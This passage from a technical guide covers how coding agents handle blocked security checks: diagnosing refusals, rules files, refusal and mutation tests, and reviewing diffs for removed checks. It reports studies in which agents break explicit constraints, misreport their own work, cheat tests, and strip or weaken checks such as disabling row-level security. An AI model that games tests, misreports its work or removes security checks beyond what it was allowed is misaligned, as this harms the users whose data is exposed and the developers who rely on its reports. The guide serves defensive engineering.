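Real results would probably be a mixture. The condition in which agents are asked about the policy also needs a control, because the question might make an agent more careful by signaling that the policy matters, without teaching it anything. Another group of agents should therefore answer an equally long question about something unrelated, such as the format of invoice numbers. If both questions reduce removals equally, the reduction came from pausing to answer a question rather than from thinking about the policy's purpose.

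Researchers could also copy a session from the hidden condition just before the edit, let the original continue and ask the copy what the check is for. This would show how often an agent removes a check whose purpose the same model can explain at that moment. It wouldn't show whether the original had already worked out the purpose, because the question might have prompted the copy to do so.

Researchers would need roughly 120 runs in each condition to reliably distinguish a removal rate of 30 per cent from one of 15 per cent. They should also include some programs in which the check is wrong. Otherwise, a model that never touches a check would appear to understand all of them.

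Yan and Yao tested a prompt similar to the stated condition, but it listed pitfalls to avoid instead of giving the purpose of an existing check. For cross-site scripting, the list cut the share of Llama's answers that were flagged from 54.9 to 15.7 per cent, which suggests that the model could already write the safer code but often didn't without a reminder. For unsafe deserialization, the flagged share fell from 64.7 to 11.8 per cent, but the share of answers that did what the task required also fell, from 58.8 to 15.7 per cent. An experiment that counted only surviving checks would miss cases where the check survives but the code still doesn't do its task.

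## Finding out whether the check or the calling code is wrong

When a security check blocks an operation, the error message rarely shows whether the calling code is wrong, the check is wrong or the refusal was right. A developer or a coding agent can usually find out by working through these steps before editing anything:

1. Find the exact rule that refused the operation, down to the policy, line or condition.
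2. Find out which user and which input the rule received.
3. Find out what the rule is meant to refuse, from tests, version history, comments or a written policy.
4. Decide whether this caller should be allowed to do what they were trying to do.
5. Choose what to change, using the answers to steps 2 and 4.

| Should the caller be allowed to do this? | Did the rule receive the right user and input? | What to do |
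|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Correct the calling code |
| Yes | Yes | Correct the rule so that it allows this operation and as little else as possible |
| No | Either | Leave the refusal in place and report it |
| Unknown | Either | Leave the refusal in place and ask whoever is responsible for the data |

Step 4 is about what the caller was trying to do, which may differ from the request the program sent. That difference causes many blocked operations.

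In step 3, a refusal test is the best evidence, because it specifies a forbidden request and anyone can run it. The commit that added the rule may describe the incident that led to it. A comment is useful but may be out of date. If none of these explains the rule's purpose, the rule may still have one that nobody wrote down.

Similar code nearby is a poor guide, because it may lack a protection it needs. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five current agents on filling in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each project had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere followed a safe pattern, such as checking bounds, and one where it followed an unsafe pattern. On average, the agents wrote secure code 35 percentage points less often in the unsafe version. An agent that finds three routes without a login check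 could likewise conclude that the fourth doesn't need one.

### Diagnosing the blocked invoice

In the invoices example, the error is `new row violates row-level security policy for table "invoices"`. This rules out a missing grant, which would have produced "permission denied". The next thing to look up is which policies apply. It is safer to ask the live database than to read the SQL file, since someone may have changed a policy in the dashboard:

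```sql
select policyname, cmd, roles, with_check
from pg_policies
where tablename = 'invoices';
```

The query returns one policy, "owners only". It applies to signed-in users and requires `auth.uid() = owner_id`. So either the database did not treat the request as coming from a signed-in user, or the two values did not match.

The server code sends `{ amount: 250 }`, which leaves `owner_id` empty. That could explain the error, but so could a missing customer session. If the server had failed to pass on the session, the request would have reached the database as an anonymous visitor's. No policy on the table admits anonymous visitors, so if they had the usual grants, PostgreSQL would have given the same message, and filling in `owner_id` would not have helped. A temporary database function that returns `auth.uid()`, called through the same connection, shows which cause applies. Here it returns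 the customer's identifier, so the server is passing on the session and the empty column is the problem.

You can infer most of the policy's purpose from its name. The test "a stranger cannot open an invoice" confirms it, and the commit that added the policy may contain more detail.

A signed-in customer should be able to save their own invoice, but the code sent the database an invoice with no owner. The policy correctly rejected this invoice, which no customer could have opened afterwards. The calling code is therefore wrong, and the right repair is the one described at the start that fills in `owner_id` from the user's verified session. The developer could instead give the column a default value of `auth.uid()`, which would cover any other code that leaves it out.

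A small change to the story leads to a different result. Suppose a support employee is signed in and saves an invoice on a customer's behalf. The message is the same, but now both values are correct: `auth.uid()` is the employee and `owner_id` is the customer. Whether support staff may create invoices for customers is a business decision, and nothing in the project records one. The agent should leave the policy alone and report something like this:

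```text
The "owners only" policy refused this invoice because you are signed in
as support staff and the invoice belongs to a customer. I have not changed
the policy. Should support staff be able to create invoices for customers?
```

### When the check is the bug

The billing application also validates customers' names:

```js
function validateName(name) {
  if (!/^[A-Za-z -]{1,80}$/.test(name)) throw new Error("Invalid name");
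  return name;
}
```

The pattern accepts up to 80 unaccented letters, spaces and hyphens. A customer called O'Brien tries to register and gets the error "Invalid name".

The validator accepts "OBrien" and rejects "O'Brien", so the list of permitted characters caused the refusal, not the length limit. Next, the agent should log the exact text that the validator received. If it was `O&#39;Brien`, earlier code replaced the apostrophe with its HTML entity and needs correcting. In this case the logged text has an ordinary apostrophe, so the input was right.

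Suppose the commit that added the pattern has the message "block SQL injection in name field". An apostrophe can end a piece of text in an SQL command, so it is dangerous if a program pastes names straight into its commands. Parameterised queries remove that danger without restricting names, so the agent should check every query that uses the name. If any query still pastes the name in, the developer needs to fix it first, because the validator may be its only protection.

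O'Brien should obviously be able to register under his own name. The validator received the right input and refused something it should have accepted, so this time the check is wrong. The narrowest correction adds the straight apostrophe and the curly one that many phones type:

```diff
- if (!/^[A-Za-z -]{1,80}$/.test(name)) throw new Error("Invalid name");
+ if (!/^[A-Za-z '’-]{1,80}$/.test(name)) throw new Error("Invalid name");
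```

One way to judge a correction like this is to ask whether the intended policy allows every input that the old check refused and the new one accepts. Here those inputs are names that contain apostrophes, including names made only of apostrophes, which are implausible but harmless once the queries are parameterised. The new check still rejects digits, semicolons, angle brackets and overlong names. Deleting the validation call would also let O'Brien register, but it would let all of those through too.

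The opposite mistake is to change the calling code when the check is wrong. An agent told never to change a check might strip the apostrophe from "O'Brien" before validation. Registration would then succeed with the check unchanged, but the customer's invoices would be addressed to "OBrien".

The pattern also rejects "José", which is probably a mistake too. But nobody has reported it, and accepting every alphabet is a larger change than accepting an apostrophe, so the agent should mention it and let the developer decide.

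### Getting an agent to follow the procedure

An agent won't necessarily work through these steps unprompted. Developers can make it more likely in three ways.

The first is to put the purpose of a check next to the check, where the agent will find it while investigating. PostgreSQL can store a comment with the policy itself, so an agent that inspects the database without opening the SQL file can look it up too:

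```sql
comment on policy "owners only" on invoices is
  'Customers compete with each other. Only the owner may read or change
   an invoice. If an insert fails here, check owner_id and the session.';
```

The second is to require a written diagnosis before any edit to a check, and the third is to require a person's approval for the edit. Both can go in the project's rules file, which the harness adds to every request:

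```text
If a security check blocks an operation, do not edit the check yet.
First write down:
1. the rule that refused, with its file and line
2. the user and input it received, copied from a log or query
3. what the rule is meant to refuse, and where you found that
4. whether this user should be allowed to do this: yes, no or unknown
If the answer is no or unknown, leave the check alone and tell me.
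If the check itself is wrong, show me the smallest correction and what
it will still refuse, then wait for my approval.
```

People can review a change better if the approval request includes the diagnosis. A person who sees only "Allow edit to `policies.sql`?" has little information to judge the edit and may click yes to get the feature working. Most of the diagnosis needs only read access, so until someone approves a change, the agent can use a database login that can't change policies. Automatic gates can block unapproved changes when an agent ignores the instruction to ask.

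### How reliably agents follow written rules

Agents often ignore instructions, so a rules file can't be the only safeguard. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it did. The largest category, at 38.3 per cent, was the agent breaking an explicit constraint. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal SQL change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow.

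The 38.3 per cent is a share of visible failures, not of all instructions, because the study didn't count the instructions that agents followed. It also leaves out breaches that the developer didn't notice or didn't mention, which probably include many removed security checks. GPT-5.4 found and labelled the episodes, and its category labels matched those of human experts in 84 per cent of a sample.

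The share was higher for agents that run in a terminal (49.5 per cent) than for those built into a code editor (32.3 per cent), though developers may give the two kinds different work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers corrected agents less often per message, but broken constraints made up a growing share of the corrections.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured how often Claude Code followed one trivial instruction in a rules file, which was to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied for 60 to 68 per cent of functions, depending on the length of the file. The agent never wrote the comment without the instruction.

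Compliance depended on the task. It was 71 per cent when the agent built a new analytics page and 45 per cent when it reworked an existing sidebar. Repairs also change existing code, so the lower figure may be more relevant to them, but the sidebar was the only task of that kind. Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 per cent with each further function, although the decline was uneven and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. Disabling a policy matters much more than forgetting a comment, and an agent may take a security rule more seriously, but this agent ignored a very simple instruction about a third of the time.

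DAPLab blames the growth of rules files. In its account of the agent Cline running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the files become huge and their rules begin to conflict, so the agent has no clear way to choose between them or disregards them all. The account describes one developer's experience and gives no rates, and McMillan's results only partly support it. Compliance was similar for files of 25 and 500 lines, and also similar with a contradictory rule elsewhere in the project (64.1 per cent) and without one (63.7 per cent).

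A conflict can matter more when the rules determine what the program does. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents the same 278-word rules file. One rule told them to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request. Another told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for such keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete when its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri wrote the tests to favour the task over the rule and ran each combination once, so the result doesn't show how often a conflict causes such a drop.

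Dhuri also tested what agents do when they meet a boundary, such as a web address that returns 403 next to an older one marked "do not use". In 90 steps, agents tried to cross a boundary 3 times without the rules file and twice with it. These are too few attempts to tell whether the file helped.

Other evidence is more favourable to rules files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that four agents generally followed the instructions in such files and ran more tests as a result, but they cost more to run and didn't solve significantly more tasks. It recommends including only specific instructions that the agent couldn't get from the code. The kind of rule may also matter. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites one study in which the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and another in which rules files held mostly workflow and formatting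 rules. "Do not edit a security check without approval" is a specific prohibition, so it is the kind of rule most likely to help.

### Whether security prompts make code safer

An agent's code may be insecure even when the agent takes an instruction about security into account. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each task asks for a feature that human developers once implemented with a vulnerability. The prompt doesn't mention the vulnerability, and separate tests measure whether the feature works and whether it is secure.

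They compared three prompts using Claude 4 Sonnet in an agent framework called SWE-agent:

| Security prompt | Feature works | Feature works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder to consider security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent first picks likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt names the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The more specific prompts produced only five or six additional secure solutions among the 186 tasks. Asking the agent to pick the weaknesses also reduced the number of working features by about 13. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may have concentrated on security and neglected other requirements. They didn't test the agent without a security prompt, so the results don't show how much the general reminder helped.

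The agent was also poor at predicting weaknesses. It picked about seven types of weakness per task, when most tasks had only one. Among solutions that worked but were insecure, its picks covered only 56 per cent of the actual weaknesses.

Reminders helped more with the newer models that Sun and colleagues tested. When similar code in the project was unsafe, a one-sentence reminder to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities raised the share of attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code from 42 to 68 per cent. When the similar code was safe, the share rose from 91 to 100 per cent. A reminder is therefore worth including, but even with one, the share was 32 points lower when the similar code was unsafe.

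Agents wrote new code in both studies, so the results measured missing protections. When an operation is blocked, the agent's task is easier in one respect, because the protection already exists and the agent only needs to leave it alone.

### Whether a written diagnosis helps

Some mistakes happen because the agent edits before investigating. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 11.6 per cent of the episodes involved a wrong diagnosis of the project. In 41 per cent of those, the agent apparently acted before gathering enough information, although the labels for causes were less reliable than those for categories. In one session, a build failed with errors that named specific files. The agent replied that those files didn't exist and blamed outdated settings at the hosting company. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors. Requiring the agent to copy the failing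 rule and its input from a log would make such guesses harder.

Asking an agent a direct question can also bring out knowledge it hasn't used. Sun and colleagues took insecure code that three agents had just written and asked each agent whether its code contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 64 to 76 per cent of cases. Without being asked, the five agents warned the user about it in at most 12 per cent of cases, and three of them never did. The researchers asked only about code they knew to be insecure, so it is unclear how often the question would produce false alarms about sound code. They also didn't test whether asking before the agent had finished would have changed the code.

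Mao and colleagues tested the rule most similar to the one proposed here. Their written rule, described earlier, required new evidence before an agent undid verified work, and it sharply reduced damage. None of these studies tests the full procedure on blocked operations or measures the effect of a comment that explains a check's purpose.

A written diagnosis can also be wrong, or the agent can ignore it. DAPLab found that even when a rules file led an agent to the root cause of a larger bug, the agent could still write a superficial fix. DAPLab's developer had more success making the agent write a plan in a separate file, then review, test and tick off each step before starting the next. Agents also misreported their own work in 22.6 per cent of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' data. A reviewer should therefore compare the user and input in the diagnosis with the log before approving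 a change to a check. In the invoices example, the reviewer only needs to look at the row the server sent, which has an amount but no owner.

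## Writing tests that fail when a check is gone

A refusal test attempts a forbidden operation and fails if the operation succeeds. It can catch a missing security check whatever the agent was told, which is useful because an agent can ignore a rule to leave those checks alone.

### The four repairs under test

The table below shows how one functional test and three refusal tests turn out after each of the four repairs to the invoices example. It rests on four assumptions:

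- Signed-in users and anonymous visitors both have full grants on the table, as on many existing Supabase projects.
- The server has no login or ownership checks of its own. It requests all invoices and relies on the policy to filter them.
- In the third repair, the server uses the secret key both to save invoices and to list them.
- The first three tests go through the server. The last sends a row straight to the database with the user's own session and the publishable key, which anyone can copy from the web page.

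| Repair | Owner creates and lists an invoice | Second signed-in user lists invoices | Anonymous visitor lists invoices | User submits another user's `owner_id` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable row-level security | Pass | Fail: sees every invoice | Fail: sees every invoice | Fail: the database stores the row |
| Replace both conditions with `true` | Pass | Fail: sees every invoice | Pass: sees none | Fail: the database stores the row |
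| Use the secret key on the server | Pass | Fail: sees every invoice | Fail: sees every invoice | Pass: the policy refuses the row |
| Set `owner_id` from the session | Pass | Pass: sees only their own | Pass: sees none | Pass: the policy refuses the row |

After the second repair, anonymous visitors still see nothing because the policy covers only signed-in users.

After the third repair, the server's connection skips the policy, so the server returns every invoice to anyone who asks. The policy hasn't changed and still blocks a forged row sent directly to the database, so the repair would pass if a team ran all its refusal tests there. Refusal tests therefore need to cover each route to the data.

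All four repairs pass the functional test, so an agent that has only that test can't tell them apart. A stricter test could also check that the saved invoice includes its owner, but it would still pass if the agent filled in the owner and left row-level security off.

If the server used the secret key only for saving, the new invoice would be missing from the owner's list, so the functional test would fail and the three refusal tests would pass.

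The test with a second signed-in user alone rejects all three bad repairs in the table. The other two refusal tests catch leftovers from earlier attempts. If the agent eventually fills in `owner_id` but leaves the WITH CHECK condition at `true`, strangers still can't list anyone's invoices, but they can create invoices in another customer's name, and only the last test fails. If the agent suspected a missing session and added a policy that lets anonymous visitors read everything, only the anonymous test fails. PostgreSQL also lets a policy cover a single command, such as updates, so the team should test changing and deleting invoices too.

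Functional tests miss most of the security flaws in code written by current agents. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent writes missing code from a specification that never mentions security, and the result is graded by hidden functional and security tests. Across six models, 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of solutions passed the functional tests, but only 16.4 to 25.1 per cent passed both kinds. On the access control tasks, which most resemble the invoices example, 91.7 per cent passed the functional tests and 18.3 per cent passed both. These failures are mostly protections that the agents never wrote, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents remove existing ones.

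### Testing the effect

A refusal test should check whether the application disclosed or changed any data, because error messages and status codes are less reliable. When a stranger tries to change someone else's invoice, PostgreSQL returns no error, so a test that expects an error would fail even though the policy worked. If the team later revokes the anonymous grants, a visitor who lists invoices will get "permission denied" instead of an empty list. Neither response discloses an invoice, so a test that looks only for disclosed invoices passes with either one.

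One test for the billing application could look like this:

```js
test("another customer cannot read or change an invoice", async () => {
  const id  = await saveInvoice(alice, 250);
  const own = await saveInvoice(bob, 80);

  // Both customers can use the application normally.
  expect(await readAmount(alice, id)).toBe(250);
  expect(await readAmount(bob, own)).toBe(80);

  // Bob can neither see Alice's invoice nor change it.
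  expect(await readAmount(bob, id)).toBeUndefined();
  await tryToSetAmount(bob, id, 1);
  expect(await readAmount(alice, id)).toBe(250);
});
```

The helper functions send requests through the application as the named customer. `tryToSetAmount` ignores any error, because the test checks only whether the amount on Alice's invoice is still 250.

Testing for the wording of a fix is even less reliable. Wu and colleagues took most of their scenarios from a collection called CVE-Factory and found its tests unfit for grading. Many of its security tests searched the source file for a keyword or the text of an error message, and some never loaded the program. One suite matched patterns in a web page that the program served, and it passed after someone added a single comment line. An agent could pass tests like these without fixing the vulnerability.

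Wu and colleagues also looked at tests from other benchmarks. One test in SALLM tries to delete a protected file and checks for an expected error message, but doesn't check that the file still exists. One test in SusVibes, the benchmark from Zhao and colleagues, checks that the code calls a particular defensive function. That test could reject a sound repair that protects the data another way, or accept code that calls the function but ignores its result.

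For their own benchmark, Wu and colleagues had an agent write new tests and five security experts review them. Each security test attacks the running program from outside, for example through a web request, and checks the result. To catch any remaining tests that only read the source, they pasted every line of the official fix into the vulnerable code as a comment. The comments didn't change the program's behavior, so the security tests still had to fail.

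### Making sure the right check refuses

A forbidden request can fail for reasons unrelated to the check under test. Suppose a test sends this row to the database as Bob:

```js
{ owner_id: alice.id }
```

Suppose a test tries to insert a row that the row-level security policy should refuse, but the row also lacks the required `amount`. The policy refuses the row, and the test passes. If somebody disables row-level security, the test still passes because the database refuses the row for its missing amount. Checking that no row was stored doesn't help, because no row is stored in either case. The test needs a row that violates only the policy, such as `{ owner_id: alice.id, amount: 250 }`.

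An agent made this mistake in *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents must find and repair vulnerabilities planted in small projects. One project accepted changes to a device's configuration. Each request had to state the current version of the configuration and include a nonce, a value the server should accept only once so that an attacker can't resend an old request. The code never checked whether an earlier request had used the same nonce.

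The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, repaired other parts of the program but left this flaw. It then wrote a test that sent the same request twice and expected the second to fail with status 409. The server refused the second request with that status because the first had changed the configuration's version, so the version in the second was out of date. The test passed, which made the protection seem to work.

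Luo and colleagues' own test sent the current version with the used nonce. The server accepted the request and changed a setting from 22 to 99, while the setting stayed at 22 in the correct reference solution. Both programs accepted a request with a fresh nonce, so the rest of the request was valid.

That last request is a control. It must succeed, and it differs from the forbidden request only in the condition being tested. The invoice test also has controls, which check that Alice can read her invoice and Bob can read his own. Without them, the test could pass because the table was empty or Bob's session had expired.

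Controls also catch a program that refuses everything. Wu and colleagues ran their tests on tasks with the missing code still unwritten, where the security tests should have failed. In eight of 762 tasks the security tests passed, mostly because the service couldn't start without that code, so no attack could succeed. They withdrew those tasks. They also required the security and functional tests to reach the program by the same route, so an agent that switched off the route to pass the security tests would fail the functional tests.

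The test should also use the same database role as a real user. Many test suites connect as a superuser or the table's owner because that makes preparing data easier. But the policies normally don't apply to those roles, so the query would return every invoice and a refusal test would fail even if the policy were correct. An agent could then try to fix a policy that already works, or weaken the test.

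### Deleting the check on purpose

The simplest way to find out whether a refusal test works is to delete the check and run it. For the invoice policy, the table's owner can do this on a copy of the database:

```sql
alter table invoices disable row level security;
-- Run the refusal tests. They should fail.
alter table invoices enable row level security;
-- Run them again. They should pass.
```

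A test that passes both times isn't testing the policy. The team should then repeat the exercise with `using (true)` and `with check (true)`, one at a time, because a test may fail after one change but still pass after the other.

This is a form of mutation testing, in which developers introduce small faults into a program and count how many the tests detect. Researchers have applied it to access control for years. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes a set of faults to introduce into access policies, one per faulty version. One fault turns a prohibition into a permission, much as `using (true)` does. Another changes the default decision, which applies when no rule covers a request. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) covers later work that generates test requests automatically and judges them by the share of faults they detect. It also notes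 a drawback, which is that a person has to decide whether each response is correct.

Deliberately deleting checks can expose large gaps in a test suite that looks thorough. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, tested a program he had written to verify that published results match their evidence files. An outside engineer had already fooled it by declaring a result of 9999 when the evidence showed 3, then replacing the evidence file with the word `null`. The verifier had nothing to compare, so it found no mismatch and approved the result.

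After fixing this, Hill deleted the verifier's 112 refusal statements one at a time and ran every test after each deletion. In 75 cases no test failed, so a coding agent could have removed any one of those refusals and still passed every test. Hill had also prepared 16 falsified bundles to prove that the verifier could refuse, but on their own they detected only 10 of the deletions.

He then compared two ways to improve the tests:

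| Tests | Deletions detected |
|---|---|
| Original tests | 37 of 112 (33%) |
| With regression tests for four more forgeries he had found | 39 of 119 (33%) |
| With a test for each refusal that still lacked one | 112 of 119 (94%) |

The total rose to 119 because the fixes added new refusals. The regression tests detected none of the 75 deletions that the original tests had missed. Developers commonly add a test after each security bug, but in this program such tests protected against almost nothing beyond those bugs.

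The comparison isn't quite fair, as Hill acknowledges. The approach in the last row took more work and built on the regression tests, and writing a test for each untested refusal will almost certainly raise this score. The results also come from only one program, measured by its own author. Another team's suite may miss more or less than two thirds of deletions, but the team can measure its own figure in the same way.

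The measurement can also go wrong. Seven times during the study, Hill's measuring tools reported success without measuring anything. In one case the result was a perfect score, and in another the tool counted any error exit as a correct refusal. Similarly, if a deletion stops the program from starting, every test fails and the deletion looks detected. The functional tests should therefore still pass after the deletion, apart from any that depend on the deleted code.

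Both benchmarks use versions of this procedure to validate their tests. Wu and colleagues ran each new pair of test suites on the vulnerable and the fixed program. The functional tests had to pass on both, and the security tests had to fail on the vulnerable program and pass on the fixed one. Of 226 scenarios from CVE-Factory, 215 met these conditions. Luo and colleagues introduced four to six separate security faults into each correct reference solution and discarded the task if the hidden tests missed any of them.

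### Keeping the tests away from the agent

A refusal test is no use if the agent can skip it or change the expected result. In the ImpossibleBench experiments described earlier, models sometimes cheated to pass even when told to leave the tests alone, so the test files need stronger protection than an instruction.

The two benchmarks keep their security tests out of the agent's environment. When an agent finishes a task in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the system starts a fresh container, copies in only the files the agent was allowed to edit, rebuilds the program, and runs the tests. A suite that can't run counts as a failure, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

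A software team can do something similar on the server that tests proposed changes. The server should use a protected copy of the refusal tests, their helper functions and the command that runs them, instead of the versions in the agent's branch. Otherwise, an agent could change the command to skip the tests without editing any test file.

The agent can still read and run most of these tests, so that it can find out when a repair has removed a security check. But if it can see every test, it may write code that blocks only the tested requests. A few hidden tests that try the same attack with different users, values and routes can catch this.

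### Writing the tests before the code

A model that has just written a repair tends to test the cases it considered while writing it, so it may miss attacks if a team also has it write the refusal tests. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports configuration files. It tested the service with 33 checks of its own, which uncovered a mistake in how the service handled corrupt files, but none of them tried a malicious file. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but all four hidden attacks succeeded because an uploaded file could make the server create objects of the attacker's choosing.

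*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes SecGent, a system in which a model writes tests before it writes code. SecGent first looks up descriptions of security weaknesses that could apply to the task. The model uses them to write one functional test and one security test, each of which can check several inputs. SecGent then freezes both tests, and the same model writes the code without seeing them. If a test fails, the model receives the failure message and may propose up to two repairs.

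Let *f* be 1 if the functional test passes and 0 if it fails, and let *s* be the same for the security test. SecGent keeps a repair only under this condition:

```text
f_new ≥ f_old  and  s_new ≥ s_old  and  at least one of them has increased
```

In the invoices example, the program starts at *f* = 0 and *s* = 1, because the owner can't save an invoice and strangers can't read one. Disabling row-level security gives *f* = 1 and *s* = 0, so the rule rejects it. Setting `owner_id` correctly gives 1 and 1, so the rule accepts it. But if the security test covers only anonymous visitors, the repair with `true` also scores 1 and 1, and the rule wrongly accepts it.

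Al Mamun and Uddin evaluated SecGent on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 small programming tasks with independent functional and security tests. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 81.2 per cent of solutions passed both kinds of test when the model received only the task. SecGent's guidance on weaknesses raised the share to 89.4 per cent, and repairs based on the frozen tests raised it to 92.1 per cent, so the guidance accounted for most of the improvement.

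Across five models, SecGent kept 291 repairs. According to CWEval's tests, 71 of them turned a failing solution into one that was both functional and secure, 11 did the reverse, and the other 209 did neither. In 66 of the 71 successes, the original code hadn't worked properly. Only 10 repairs made code secure without also making it work. Frozen tests seem to have helped mainly with ordinary bugs. The tasks started without any code, so the results don't show how well the method protects an existing check.

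The 11 failures show what can go wrong when a model writes the tests. Ten involved the four open models. In five of these, the security test rewarded unsafe behaviour. In three, the functional test checked for the wrong result, and in two it covered too few valid inputs. In one task, the model had to write a function that lists a directory's contents. The model's test wrongly required the directory's own name to appear in the list, so the model changed a correct function to add a made-up entry. Because the test was frozen to stop the model from tampering with it, nobody could correct the mistake.

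A person should therefore read what each test expects before the team freezes that test, and the agent should be able to report a test it thinks is wrong. The team can also disable the check that a refusal test is meant to protect. If the test still passes, it is faulty, whoever wrote it.

### What refusal tests miss

Refusal tests cover only attacks that somebody thought of. In another of Wu and colleagues' tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had to restore part of LocalAI, a program that runs AI models and can fetch files from addresses users supply. The agent tested its code carefully, but only with files from the folder the program was supposed to use. An address such as `file:///etc/passwd` made the server return a system file outside that folder. The code passed all 12 hidden functional tests but failed all 11 security tests. None of the six models restricted the program to the right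 folder, so asking a second model to review the tests might not have helped.

Even tests written by specialists leave gaps. In *SecProbe*, a security expert judged 8 of 100 patches incomplete although they had passed every test.

Deleting checks on purpose can't reveal that one was never written. One of the forgeries Hill found by hand exploited such a gap. His tests later detected the deletion of all 146 refusals in a newer version of the verifier. The outside engineer then replaced an evidence file with a link to a file elsewhere on the computer, and that version approved it.

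Teams also forget to list checks that do exist. The billing application might have good tests for `invoices` and none for the `invoice_totals` view or the PDF downloads. An automatic inventory can catch some of these omissions. This query lists the ordinary tables in PostgreSQL's default schema that have row-level security switched off:

```sql
select relname
from pg_class
where relnamespace = 'public'::regnamespace
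  and relkind = 'r'
  and not relrowsecurity;
```

If every table in the application should have row-level security, a test can query for tables without it and require an empty result. The test would fail if an agent disabled row-level security on an existing table or forgot to enable it on a new one. It checks a setting rather than attempting an attack, so it wouldn't detect a policy with `using (true)`, a server that uses the secret key or a view that bypasses the policies. Those cases still need refusal tests.

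## Reviewing changes for lost checks

Refusal tests catch only the lost checks that somebody anticipated, so a team should also review each change for checks that it removes. Six methods can help, listed here from least to most effort: a text search, ownership rules, a comparison of database and configuration settings, static analysis, a model reviewer and a human reviewer. A team can run the easier ones on every change and use the results to decide which changes a person should read closely.

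### Searching the diff

The forms of removal described earlier leave recognisable words in a diff, so a script can search for them:

```text
git diff main...HEAD > change.diff
grep -inE '^-.*(validate|requireLogin|requireOwner|allowed|isAdmin|security_invoker|40[13])' change.diff
grep -inE '^\+.*(using \(true\)|disable row level|csrf_exempt|verify=False|origin: true|test\.skip)' change.diff
```

One search covers deleted lines and the other covers added lines, so both cover an altered line. Together they match at least one example of each of the eight forms. Another project would need its own function names in the searches.

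The searches still miss many changes. They won't find a deleted quantity rule inside `validateInvoice`, because the deleted line contains none of the search terms. They also won't find a switch to the secret key in the server's environment settings.

A script that looks only for deleted files would miss checks deleted from files that remain. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports on 851 repairs in which coding agents cleared violations of a project's rules. An automatic scan looked for files that the agent had removed or emptied. The researchers had to read the diffs to find 21 Python repairs in which the agent kept the file but deleted behaviour that the pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) had added. In one, the agent deleted a validator from a class, and nothing else in the project did the validator's job.

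That example is unusually close to removing a check to clear an error, because deleting the validator satisfied a rule the agent had to follow. But the rule concerned how the parts of the program depend on one another, and the validator hadn't blocked an operation.

### Assigning owners to files that hold checks

Code hosting services such as GitHub let a team name owners for particular files and block any change to those files until an owner approves it. For the billing application, the rules might be:

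```text
/supabase/migrations/   @billing/security
/server/auth/           @billing/security
/server/validate.js     @billing/security
/tests/refusal/         @billing/security
/.github/CODEOWNERS     @billing/security
```

The last line protects the ownership rules themselves. The agent also needs its own account, since an agent with an owner's credentials could approve other people's changes to these files.

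Ownership rules work well for database policies, which sit in a few files, but less well for a login check, which the program defines in one file and calls from many. Deleting `requireLogin` from the PDF download changes the file that lists the routes but leaves the file in `/server/auth/` unchanged. The team could give the routes file an owner too, but the owner would then have to approve every new page. It's more practical to request the owner's approval only when the text search finds a match.

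### Comparing settings before and after

It is hard to work out a database's final policies by reading migrations, because a later migration can undo an earlier one. A team can instead build one database from the main branch and one from the proposed change, then run this query on both and compare the results:

```sql
select c.relname, c.relrowsecurity, p.policyname, p.permissive,
       p.roles, p.cmd, p.qual, p.with_check
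from pg_class c
left join pg_policies p
  on p.schemaname = 'public' and p.tablename = c.relname
where c.relnamespace = 'public'::regnamespace and c.relkind = 'r'
order by c.relname, p.policyname;
```

If an agent replaces the USING condition with `true`, the `qual` column changes. If it disables row-level security, the policy stays in the list and only `relrowsecurity` changes, so the query needs both columns. Running the query on the live database as well would reveal changes that somebody made in the dashboard. The query doesn't cover grants, views or the key that the server uses.

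Configuration scanners such as Checkov allow the same comparison for cloud settings. Agyekum and Santos found that the strongest sign of a security regression in their Terraform repairs was "check volatility", or how much the scanner's results changed from one version to the next. Steps with a regression exceeded other steps by 1.49 standard deviations on this measure, compared with 0.90 for the number of lines changed. Some of that difference follows by definition, because losing a protection changes a scanner result. Still, a change that alters many scanner results is worth reviewing early, even if the total number of warnings has fallen.

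### Why static analysis can miss a deleted check

A typical static analysis rule looks for untrusted input, a dangerous operation and a path between them with no recognised defence. Suppose an agent deletes the validation call from the billing application and leaves this code:

```js
const invoice = req.body;
await db.query(
  "insert into invoices (quantity, price) values ($1, $2)",
  [invoice.quantity, invoice.price]);
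```

The query is parameterised, so it doesn't match the pattern for SQL injection. The program now accepts a quantity of -100, but a general-purpose tool has no rule that quantities must be positive. The fault is a missing function call, and the code looks the same as code that never needed the call.

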